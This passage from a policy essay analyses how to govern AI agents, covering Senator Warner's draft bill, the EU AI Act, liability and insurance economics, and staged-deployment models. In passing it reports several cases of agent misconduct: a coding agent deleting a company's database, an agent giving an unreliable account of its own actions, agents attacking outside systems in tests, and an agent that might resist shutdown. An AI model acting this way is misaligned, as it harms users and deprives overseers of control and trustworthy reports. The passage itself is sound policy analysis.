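Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act addresses a different fear, that the agent secretly works for somebody else. He released it as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that a provider would have to register a consumer's agent with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent could represent anyone. The agent's legal duties would include:

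- protecting the user's data;
- keeping records of its actions in real time and showing them to the user;
- not benefiting itself at the user's expense or going against the user's instructions;
- not passing its authority to another agent without express permission, which the user can withdraw.

Private bodies recognised by the FTC could certify that an agent meets these duties. If a certified agent led to a dispute, a court would presume that the provider had complied until the other side proved otherwise. So if the refund agent accepted the streaming company's half-price offer in return for a commission, the user would have a claim, but a certificate would make that claim harder to win.

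The draft would also give people more freedom to use agents, which websites can now try to keep out. Any platform with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to maintain an interface through which outside agents could act for its users, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. An Amazon customer could have an agent of her choice shop for her, and if she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to act in her interests. Goodman compares the access requirement to a 1968 ruling that made the US telephone monopoly let customers attach their own equipment to its network. Someone who favours permissionless experimentation could like this half of the draft and dislike the other, but the two belong together because a platform has a better excuse to refuse outside agents if nobody knows who built them or can hold them to any standard.

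Open access may still be hard to enforce. The European Union has a similar rule for the largest platforms, but Goodman notes that the EU has struggled to apply it to Apple and Meta. A platform could also refuse an agent for security reasons, sometimes rightly, since a hijacked agent would use the same interface.

Breaches of the duty of loyalty are hard to detect because a log can show which shop an agent bought a lamp from, but not reliably why it chose that shop. Goodman writes that dependable explanations from an agent's chain of thought aren't available yet, and the Replit case showed that an agent's own account can be unreliable. Even an honest agent has to guess whether its user cares more about price, quality or how a product was made, and a bad guess can look just like favouritism.

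An auditor can test an agent for commercial bias without knowing the reasons for its choices. The auditor can offer the agent 1,000 pairs of identical lamps at the same price, where only one seller in each pair pays the developer a commission. A loyal agent should pick the paying seller about 500 times. If it picks that seller 700 times, chance is not a believable explanation. The test works less well when the products differ, and it can't show whether the agent was biased in any single purchase. But it would catch the developer described in The Regulatory Review, whose hidden instructions favour retailers that share revenue.

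Goodman says that government support for standards and independent auditors can help create the technology that the draft requires, which critics complain doesn't exist. This is reasonable for audits, where the methods are already partly available, but riskier for the registration requirement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the President can dismiss the heads of independent agencies, which leaves the FTC more exposed to political pressure. An agency that can refuse to register an AI agent also has something close to a licensing power. Warner could limit the danger by making registration automatic for any provider that files the required information.

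### The European Union's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act doesn't mention agents, so an agent counts as an AI system like any other, and the rules for it depend mainly on what it is used for. The Act bans a few uses. It puts strict conditions on "high-risk" ones, such as selecting job applicants, assessing a person's credit and running safety systems for electricity supply. Most other systems are subject to few rules or none. The refund agent would mainly have to make clear to the people it dealt with that it was an AI.

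If a company used the same software to sort job applications, the requirements would be much heavier. The provider would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee the system. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and enters the system in an EU database. The company using the agent would have to assign a competent person to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. For a large company, the maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

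None of this applies yet to the agent that sorts job applications. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for sensitive uses like hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards weren't ready. This supports Thierer's worry about early rules, though the problem was less that legislators froze a bad design than that they promised details nobody had finished. Companies that waited did better than those that spent money preparing on time.

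Since August 2025, the developers of the largest models have had separate duties to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the reporting duty has important limits.

Sorting systems by purpose works badly for agents because the user often supplies the purpose. An office assistant that schedules meetings one day may rank job applicants the next because a manager asked it to. Under the Act, an employer that changes a system's purpose like this can take on the provider's duties, probably without realising it. Purpose also predicts accidents poorly. Ordinary coding agents aren't on the high-risk list, so the Act's strictest rules would not have covered the one that deleted PocketOS's database, even if those rules had not been delayed.

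An agent's purpose matters for some harms. For example, a hiring agent with very narrow permissions can still reject people because of their race. It is probably better to use both tests, so that an agent faces strict duties if it makes important decisions about people or if it can do damage that is hard to undo.

### Singapore and China

Singapore has gone furthest in writing rules on what an agent can do. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agents. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access from the start, give each agent its own identity, and decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, particularly irreversible ones. It also recommends testing how an agent carries out a whole task, releasing it gradually and monitoring it afterwards. The framework notes that people can become too ready to approve whatever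 an agent proposes.

Either the limits on access or the approval step would probably have prevented the accident at PocketOS. But the framework is voluntary. Companies submit nothing, nobody checks whether they comply, and only Singapore's general laws apply if something goes wrong. On the other hand, a guide is quicker to revise than a statute, which is valuable while agents are changing this fast.

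China's main rules for generative AI, which date from 2023, are binding. A company that offers the public a service able to influence public opinion must assess its security and file the results with the authorities before launch. Under the accompanying technical standard, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions, tests the model on at least 1,000 of them chosen at random, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90% of those.

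This is a real check before release, but it was designed for chatbots. A model could answer every question acceptably and still delete a database if given the password. The 2023 rules also exempt systems not offered to the public, such as a coding agent that works only on its owner's servers. For OpenClaw, the authorities relied on workplace bans instead.

A legislature could combine the two approaches by making a few of Singapore's recommendations compulsory for agents that can do lasting damage. A bank, for example, might have to show its regulator that an agent's payment limit holds when the agent tries to exceed it. The bank would not need a new licence each time the model changed, as long as the payment system enforced the limit and the bank retested it.

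## Liability and insurance after harm occurs

If the payment limit on a bank's AI agent fails and the agent sends a customer's savings to a stranger, liability law decides who bears the loss. People who think existing law is enough also rely on the threat of liability to make the bank careful beforehand.

### Negligence

The car rental firms that relied on PocketOS's database were not at fault for its loss. A court could consider holding four companies liable: Anthropic for the model, Cursor for the coding tool, PocketOS for the stray access token, and Railway for the immediate deletion.

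Under negligence, a party pays for harm if it owed the victim a duty of care and caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. US courts sometimes apply a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. A 48-hour delay on deletions costs a host very little, so Railway might well have failed this test.

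Foreseeability is a bigger obstacle. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will open the mail program and write text, but an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt. The defence that a harm was unforeseeable should weaken as the risks become better known. After PocketOS, for example, a company can hardly claim that nobody could have expected a coding agent to misuse a stray token.

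The victim also has to prove what the company did wrong, and most of the evidence is inside the company. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability but would relax this requirement. If a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or that clearly defies legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A judge could even make the developer prove that it was careful. Ramakrishnan would also let victims recover for some purely financial losses, which US negligence law often excludes. Without that change, victims would go uncompensated for much of the harm agents do.

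A developer may defend itself by arguing that the user should have stepped in. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that this defence should fail if the developer's design kept the user from seeing what the agent's sub-agents were doing. The same reasoning should cover a stop command that doesn't work.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm even if it was careful, so the victim does not have to reconstruct how a company trained or supervised its agent.

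Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm their models cause while capturing only part of the benefit. If a user asks for code that probably has an innocent purpose but could injure someone, a strictly liable developer has a strong reason to refuse. Supporters of strict liability would subsidise AI development to make up for the lost benefits, but a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about that code.

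This is a good objection to strict liability for developers. It is weaker when applied to a company that deploys an agent to tidy its own records, since that company gets most of the benefit.

A narrower rule would impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. US courts have generally refused to apply this kind of liability to sellers of dangerous products. Under an influential summary of US law, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous. So the more widespread a dangerous kind of agent became, the harder it would be to hold anyone strictly liable for it, a result legislatures would be unlikely to want.

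The European Union has gone further. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Directive 2024/2853 treats software and AI as products, holds their makers strictly liable for defects, and lets a court presume a defect if a company withholds evidence. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't have helped the rental firms. In the US, whether AI is a product or a service is still unsettled.

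### Principal and agent

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as employees and estate agents. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) uses this law as a guide to what the rules for AI agents should be, without claiming that it applies to them directly.

A principal is liable for wrongs that an agent commits within the authority the principal gave. In the refund task, a user who told the agent to get the money back by any means might be liable for the false date on the form. A principal is also liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents, which would extend liability well beyond the user.

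Other parts of agency law fit AI agents badly. Liability has traditionally depended on how much control the principal has, so a company could reduce its liability by leaving its agent unsupervised. An agent with special skills must also meet a higher standard of care. Kolt worries that rich developers would therefore avoid building specialised agents and leave them to poorer companies that would build them less safely.

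Kolt would instead assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. This is a sensible test, but one company may meet the first criterion and another the second. In the PocketOS case, Railway could have prevented the loss most easily, while Anthropic probably had the most money. A court would still have to decide how to divide the damages.

Holding an AI agent itself liable would be no use. Fines and prison deter people because people value money and freedom, and Kolt notes that an agent designed to value its freedom might resist being shut down. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues against giving agents legal personhood because corporations, Hindu idols and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom a court can question and replace,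 while an agent may have no such person.

### Early rulings

The best-known rulings so far concern chatbots and screening software, but they give some idea of how courts may treat agents. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

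That year a federal court in California let a job applicant sue Workday for discrimination. Workday's software screens applications for employers, and the court accepted that the company itself could be liable as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. A supplier therefore can't always leave liability to its customers.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that a chatbot app was a defective product. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the company was at fault. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that no established doctrine yet covers the failures of autonomous agents.

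### When liability is enough

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, because it lets them choose their own precautions. This is often true of agents, since a deployer knows what its agent can access and a developer has the test results. But some risks are unknown to everyone, and Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating them. When Anthropic searched its test records for break-ins, it produced evidence that a victim's lawyer could use. Anthropic published the results, but a company in worse financial shape might have preferred not to search its records.

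Compensation depends partly on whether the injurer can pay. A large developer can pay for a deleted database, but a hobbyist running OpenClaw may not be able to. No company could pay for the damage from the botnet Amodei fears.

Some victims can't sue because they don't know whose agent harmed them. Hugging Face had nobody to sue until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Logs and registration would make tracing easier, though criminals will avoid both. Many other victims lose too little to hire a lawyer, such as a customer who waited an extra hour for a rental car.

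Liability costs less to run than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts spend money only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful companies too. Liability doesn't help with small purchases, because a lawsuit over a £50 lamp costs more than the lamp.

Liability suits a solvent company whose agent causes a large, traceable loss, but it is much less suited to a small company with access to other people's critical systems. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape paying, and that using both is generally best.

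### A safeguard that isn't worth buying

For example, a firm with $10 million in assets might run an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in harm. A safeguard costing $400,000 would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 million, so society would gain $600,000 if the firm bought the safeguard. Under Hand's formula, a court would find the firm negligent for not buying it.

If a firm has $10 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing more harm than it can pay for, its expected loss is only $100,000, because it can't lose more than it has. It would therefore save $300,000 by skipping a $400,000 safeguard that removes the risk. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $40 million to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a firm that can't pay in full for the harm it causes "judgment proof".

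Now suppose the firm can pay in full, but victims trace the harm to it only 30% of the time. It expects to pay 30% of $1 million, or $300,000, and again skips the safeguard.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan explain in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that limited assets cap what an injurer pays, while the chance of escaping suit reduces the expected payment proportionally. The two problems therefore need different remedies. If only 30% of harms are traced to the firm responsible, a court could multiply damages of $1 million by 3.33 to bring the firm's expected payment back to $1 million. Multiplying damages would not increase the payment from a firm that has already lost all its assets.

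The difference also affects which precautions firms take. Suppose a cheaper measure, such as separate backups, would halve the damage to $50 million rather than remove the risk. The firm that is hard to trace would pay up to $150,000 for it. The firm with $10 million would pay nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it. Many of the best precautions for agents, including undo windows and spending limits, reduce the size of a loss, so poor firms have the least reason to adopt them.

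### Insurance, bonds and safe harbours

A law could require the firm to insure against the full $100 million. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $1 million without the safeguard and nothing with it. The firm would buy the safeguard and save $600,000.

Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place. Otherwise the premium is the same with or without it, and the firm gains nothing by being careful. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can then make matters worse, since the firm no longer risks even its own $10 million. Insurance also doesn't help victims trace the harm to the firm. If they find the firm only 30% of the time, the insurer expects to pay $300,000, and a discount of that size won't cover a $400,000 safeguard.

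| Firm's situation | Expected cost of skipping the safeguard | Buys the $400,000 safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, always traced | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| $10 million in assets, always traced | $100,000 | No |
| Can pay in full, traced 30% of the time | $300,000 | No |
| $10 million in assets, traced 30% of the time | $30,000 | No |
| Fully insured, always traced, insurer can check | $1,000,000 in extra premium | Yes |
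| Fully insured, always traced, insurer can't check | Nothing | No |
| Fully insured, traced 30% of the time, insurer can check | $300,000 in extra premium | No |

A posted bond is money that a firm deposits before it runs an agent and forfeits if the agent does harm. If the firm deposits its whole $10 million, its expected loss is still $100,000, but the owners can't take the money out before victims can claim it. A $40 million bond would make the safeguard worth buying, but this firm can't afford one, even though it could pay for the safeguard 25 times over. Such a requirement shuts out firms that could cover the expected harm but not the worst case, as Shavell says of minimum-asset rules in general. Someone else could post the bond for a fee, but would have to price the risk as an insurer does.

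It is sometimes easier to make a richer company liable as well. If the developer of the underlying model had to pay any damages the firm couldn't, it could require the safeguard as a condition of service. Shavell notes that this works only as far as the richer party can control the one causing the harm, which rules out developers of open-weight models.

A safe harbour limits or removes liability for firms that meet a set standard. Neither firm in the example would spend $400,000 to qualify, because even complete immunity would save the firm with limited assets only $100,000 and the hard-to-trace firm only $300,000.

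A badly designed safe harbour can also lead a firm to skip a safeguard it would otherwise have adopted. Suppose a firm can cap its liability at $5 million by completing a $50,000 checklist that doesn't reduce the risk. A rich, easily traced firm would pay for the checklist and expect to pay another $50,000 in damages. Together these cost much less than the real safeguard, and victims would bear up to $95 million of the loss. A safe harbour is more useful for encouraging disclosure, for example by barring victims from using a company's own safety investigation against it.

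*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes combining a bond with a safe harbour. A deployer would post a bond, whose size would also indicate its confidence in its agent. Its liability would be capped as long as the agent stayed within limits authorised by the people it affects. The proposal excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, which is wise because a cap on liability leaves victims worst off when the harm is largest.

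### What insurers are doing now

The insurer in the example knew that the risk was 1% and that the safeguard removed it. Real insurers have little idea of either. If an insurer put the risk at 0.3%, its largest discount would be $300,000 and the firm would skip the safeguard. If it guessed 5%, it would charge $5 million and might make a useful agent too expensive to run. Past claims are also a poor guide when a developer can change the model overnight. Thousands of customers may run agents on the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time.

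Many insurers are moving to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusions' definition of generative AI covers any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including code. That would include almost any agent built on a language model.

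It isn't clear how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* cites industry estimates that a large majority of new commercial forms include them. But Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, said he didn't know how many insurers were using them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover the harm, which the industry calls "silent coverage".

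These exclusions may matter less for agents than they seem. General liability policies mainly cover bodily injury and damage to physical property, and they usually don't count electronic data as property. A firm that deleted a customer's database would instead claim on its cyber policy or its errors-and-omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes. The law firm Jones Day (2026) writes that such policies may still cover some AI losses. The insurer Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is more worrying because it applies to errors-and-omissions policies and to any use of AI. Insurance Journal reports that no leading case has yet shown how courts will interpret the AI exclusions.

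Lawsuits are filling the gap in the data only slowly. A study by the broker Gallagher found that AI-related suits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but most AI litigation so far has been about issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. Insurers can learn little from those cases about how often agents make errors such as deleting a database.

Some insurers may prefer to charge for the risk. Since 2025 the start-up Armilla has sold cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform badly. If cover like this stays scarce, a compulsory insurance law would in effect pause deployment by small companies until an insurer offered them cover. A government could avoid this by requiring a modest amount of private cover and taking on part of the risk above it. The US did this for nuclear power in 1957, but it also capped the total that victims could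 recover.

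## When to learn by deploying and when to wait

An insurer that doesn't know how often AI agents fail can wait for better data, or it can sell a few policies and see what happens. A government deciding whether to allow a class of agents has much the same choice. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, starting with when to build on wild land, and some have recently applied the results to AI. They disagree about whether caution means going slowly, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn that a technology is harmful.

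### Option value

The idea that waiting can be valuable in itself goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). Suppose the owner of a forest could clear it for farming now or later, but couldn't restore it once it was cleared. If the owner will soon know more about what the forest is worth, waiting preserves the chance to act on that knowledge. Economists call the value of this chance option value.

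*Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that option value doesn't depend on risk aversion, so even someone who cares only about the average outcome should count it. But it exists only if waiting brings information that the decision-maker is still free to act on. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be reduced.

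Option value is also only one factor in deciding whether to wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the overall advantage of waiting can be negative even though option value never is, because a landowner who waits gives up a year's crops. An irreversible step can still be right if its benefits are large enough.

A company can switch off its own AI agent in an afternoon, so the decision to deploy is usually reversible, but the harm the agent causes may not be.

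### A two-period example

Suppose a class of agents produces a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and benefits in both periods count equally. There is a 10% chance that the class is harmful. If it is, it causes a single loss of 15 in its first period of use, and the government then stops it.

If the government allows the agents immediately, it gains a benefit of 1 in the first period and faces an expected loss of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. There is a 90% chance that the agents are safe and still running in the second period, which adds 0.9. The total is 0.4, so deploying is better than never using the agents. The table compares immediate deployment with waiting and with a trial that covers a tenth of normal use and always reveals whether the agents are safe.

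| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Wait, and study reveals the truth | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait, and only use reveals the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% trial, harm shrinks with scale | 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 10% trial, one agent can cause the whole loss | 0.1 − 1.5 = −1.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

If study reveals the truth, waiting is worth more than twice as much as deploying. If the truth can be learned only through use, a government that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Deploying at that point would be worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the government never deploys and gets nothing.

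The trial is almost as good as study if it involves a tenth of the use and does a tenth of the harm. When one agent can cause the whole loss, the trial carries the full risk for a tenth of the benefit and is the worst choice in the table. In that case, if the government can learn only by using the agents, deploying to everyone is better than both the trial and waiting. This result depends on the size of the loss. With a loss of 20, deploying would be worth −0.1, and the government should not use the agents at all.

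Leaving trials aside, a government that can learn by study should deploy immediately only if the first benefit exceeds the expected loss, which requires the chance of harm, p, to be below 1 in 15, or 6.7%. If only use can reveal the harm, deploying is worth 1 − 15p + (1 − p), which is positive when p is below 12.5%. The example's 10% lies between the two thresholds, so the government should wait if study can reveal the harm and deploy if only use can.

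A real trial may also fail to reveal the fault. Suppose a harmful class shows its fault in the 10% trial only half the time. The trial itself is worth 0.1 − 0.075 = 0.025. In the second period, the safe agents contribute 0.9, but there is a 5% chance that the government releases a harmful class that passed the trial. The net loss would then be 14, so the expected loss is 0.7. The total is 0.225, less than the 0.4 from deploying immediately. With these numbers, the trial has to reveal the fault about 64% of the time to be worth the delay.

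### Knowledge that comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for adopting such technologies slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case people find out at an unpredictable time. The sectors using it then suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some can't switch back to the old technology. The longer no disaster occurs, the more confident everyone becomes that the new technology is safe.

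A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck with it.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back to the old technology. The loss includes future damage and the output the old technology would have produced. Since μ falls with each year without a disaster, the sectors with the least to lose should adopt first and the others should follow. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

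In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

When the possible damage is large, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when output is growing fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. The second reason is less convincing for people who need the benefit soon, such as patients waiting for a drug. In sectors where the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement justifies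 faster adoption.

The 40-year figure shouldn't be taken as advice about refund agents. It depends partly on the assumption that a disaster would typically take 20 years to appear, which makes a year without one weak evidence of safety. Even 20 such years lower the probability that a class of agents is dangerous only from 20% to about 8%. If the danger typically became apparent within one year, a single year without a disaster would lower the probability by the same amount.

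The model's result about the order of adoption may be more useful. Companies that pay for only part of the damage adopt too early, and they may start in the wrong sectors, because a use that is dangerous to the public can be quite safe for the company. Keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low changes that order, while a uniform tax only slows adoption across all sectors.

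### Knowledge that comes from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops this assumption and gets a very different answer. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible use that takes place. If adoption is 30%, society has a 30% chance of discovering that a harmful technology is harmful, and it learns nothing if there is no adoption.

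The case for fast adoption is stronger when people can withdraw the technology. A government may then want full adoption even if it expects a loss in the first period, because it will learn whether to continue. If b is the benefit, d is the damage and δ is the weight on the second period, adoption is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (The January 2024 version has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoff formula gives a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 15 and equal weights, the limit is 2/16, the same 12.5% as in the two-period example. Without learning, it would be 6.7%.

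Agents cannot always be withdrawn, and Gans finds that governments should be more careful when they can't be. An optimistic government should then slow down, while a mildly pessimistic one might still allow some use in order to learn. In the two-period example, if the harmful agents kept running and caused the loss again in the second period, deploying would be worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 15) = −1, not 0.4. Someone who publishes the weights of a dangerous model is in roughly this position.

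Fisher and Hanemann made the same distinction in 1985. An oil company can't be sure what lies under the seabed until it drills, but a biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down. They argue that which case applies is an empirical question, and that where development does teach something, the amount needed matters, since one exploratory well may be enough.

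People have learned about agents both by testing them and by deploying them. The 2026 tests showed that agents would attack strangers' systems without customers having to use them first, though the tests also affected Hugging Face, outside the laboratory. Deployment revealed the gap in Railway's undo window. Gans expects laboratory results to carry over well where conditions are stable, as with many physical products, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Conditions for agents are mostly less stable, since websites, customers and scammers all adapt to them.

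Gans is less enthusiastic about speed than his model might suggest. In a commentary adapted from a lecture, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments while the damage can still be limited, and investment in making AI easier to withdraw. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that people may learn about a technology's risks from early use, which could justify trying it in a few sectors. Both sides can therefore accept a limited trial, and they differ more about what to do when people wouldn't learn enough from one.

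### Caps when the company knows more

A company usually learns about its agents before a regulator does, and it may not want to share bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator that doesn't know what the company will discover, or how quickly. The rule they find with the best worst-case result combines a fixed fee to take part, no extra charge as the company expands, and a hard cap on how far it can go. Their model is mainly about research and development, but they say expansion can also mean wider deployment.

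The cap protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose a company gains 1 from an expansion and would have to pay 5 if it caused harm, while the harm to society would be 15. The company will expand if it thinks the chance of harm is below 20%, but society gains only if the chance is below 6.7%. A company that believes the chance is 10% will go ahead when it should stop. A run of months without incidents makes this more likely, because it can make the company just confident enough to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a cap, the public's expected loss can grow without limit in some cases. Liability narrows the gap between the two thresholds but doesn't close it, since companies can't always pay for the harm they cause.

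Charging nothing extra below the cap is also deliberate. The company always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, so if bad news makes the company want to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. A charge that rises along the way could make the company stop because of the charge rather than because of bad news.

The drawback of this protection is that even a company with excellent evidence of safety has to stop at the cap, because the regulator can't tell its optimism from optimism based on weaker evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo let the cap rise or fall, but only in response to the regulator's own evidence. The regulator therefore needs experts who can judge the agents without relying on a company's assurances.

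*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning from time and learning from use in one model. It recommends a limit on how fast use can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. For example, a company might start with 1,000 users and be allowed to double the number each month unless something serious went wrong, which would take it to a million users in ten months. This seems a sensible way to stage deployment, because it gives faults that develop slowly time to appear and doesn't require anyone to know in advance which kind of learning matters more.

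The stages only help if somebody acts on the results. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, values a pilot only for how it changes the later decision to deploy. A safety trial likewise has no value if the company would expand deployment regardless of the results.

### A refund agent and a power grid

People would learn fairly little about a refund agent by waiting, because its developer can't recreate the conditions it will meet in use. They would learn a lot from a trial, and quickly, since a thousand users might file hundreds of claims in a week. Keeping the trial small also limits the harm. If each of those users lost £50, the total would be £50,000, which most companies could repay. This case is close to the trial worth 0.85 in the example, so the company should start with a small group and expand.

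The trial can still give misleading results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends moving from simulations to limited pilots and then to full use with monitoring, but warns that people often supervise a pilot more closely than they will supervise the finished system. Some faults then appear only after supervision drops. The company could reduce this problem by supervising the last part of the trial no more closely than it plans to supervise the finished system.

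Other faults appear only when many copies of an agent make the same mistake at once. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Similarly, ten million refund agents resending a claim every minute might take down a streaming company's website, though a thousand would only be a nuisance. A small trial can't reveal this kind of fault, which is a reason to limit how quickly even a fairly harmless agent is rolled out.

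An agent that can operate the switches on a power grid is a harder case. Engineers can learn a great deal by waiting to deploy it, because they can test it without giving it control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical sequence for automated controllers. Engineers first test the new controller on recorded scenarios, in simulated stress tests and on a digital twin, a detailed software copy of the real system. The controller then runs in "shadow mode", only logging what it would have done while the existing controller stays in charge. Next comes a small live release with guardrails, and full deployment follows only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the means of switching back.

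Shadow mode gives much of the information from real use without the risk. But the agent's choices never take effect, so nobody sees how the grid would have responded to them. A storm that comes once in ten years also probably won't come during the trial.

Using fewer agents doesn't make a live trial of the grid agent much safer, since one agent may be able to cause the whole loss, which is why the trial was worth −0.5 in the example. The better way to shrink the trial is to limit what the agent can control. A utility could give it a single local line, with protective equipment that it can't override. A smaller trial would then do less harm, provided that a local fault can't spread. Engineers would have to check this carefully, because the 2003 blackout in North America started with a few power lines in Ohio and cut power to about 50 million people.

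*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends this kind of check for cascading failures, along with permissions that depend on where the agent works. It would prohibit some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. For the grid, it makes sense to keep the agent in shadow mode or limit it to advising human operators until engineers have found a part of the network where its mistakes would stay small. The operators would get some of the benefit in the meantime.

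### Rivals, attackers and disagreement about the risk

These models leave out rival countries, which can change the answer in either direction. Suppose a rival deploys the agents from the example first. If any harm would stay within the rival's borders, the other country can watch and learn without risking harm itself, so waiting is worth 0.9 even when only use reveals the truth. Gans notes that learning from others in this way usually leads to too little experimentation, because each country would like another to go first. But if the harm would spread everywhere, as a botnet's might, the other country bears the expected loss of 1.5 even if it waits. Waiting is then worth −0.6, compared with 0.4 for deploying, assuming that the second country's use adds no further harm.

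Attackers also make waiting more harmful. The example assumes no loss from a period without the agents, but criminals may use similar agents during that period while hospitals and banks go without. If the loss exceeded 0.5, waiting for the results of study would be worse than deploying immediately. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change, where delay lets irreversible damage accumulate. Trials are also less informative when attackers are the main danger. A criminal has little reason to study an agent with fifty users, so a trial without incidents may be weak evidence of how well the agent will resist fraud when millions use it.

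Finally, in the example, everyone agrees that the chance of harm is 10%. At 2%, deploying immediately is worth 1.68 and waiting for study is worth 0.98. At 30%, deploying is worth −2.8 and waiting is worth 0.7. Real disagreements are wider. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters on AI's worst risks in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. Two people whose estimates differ that much can agree on the arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions about the same agent. Records of what agents have done may narrow the gap, at least for kinds of agent already in wide use.

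## What early incident data can and cannot show

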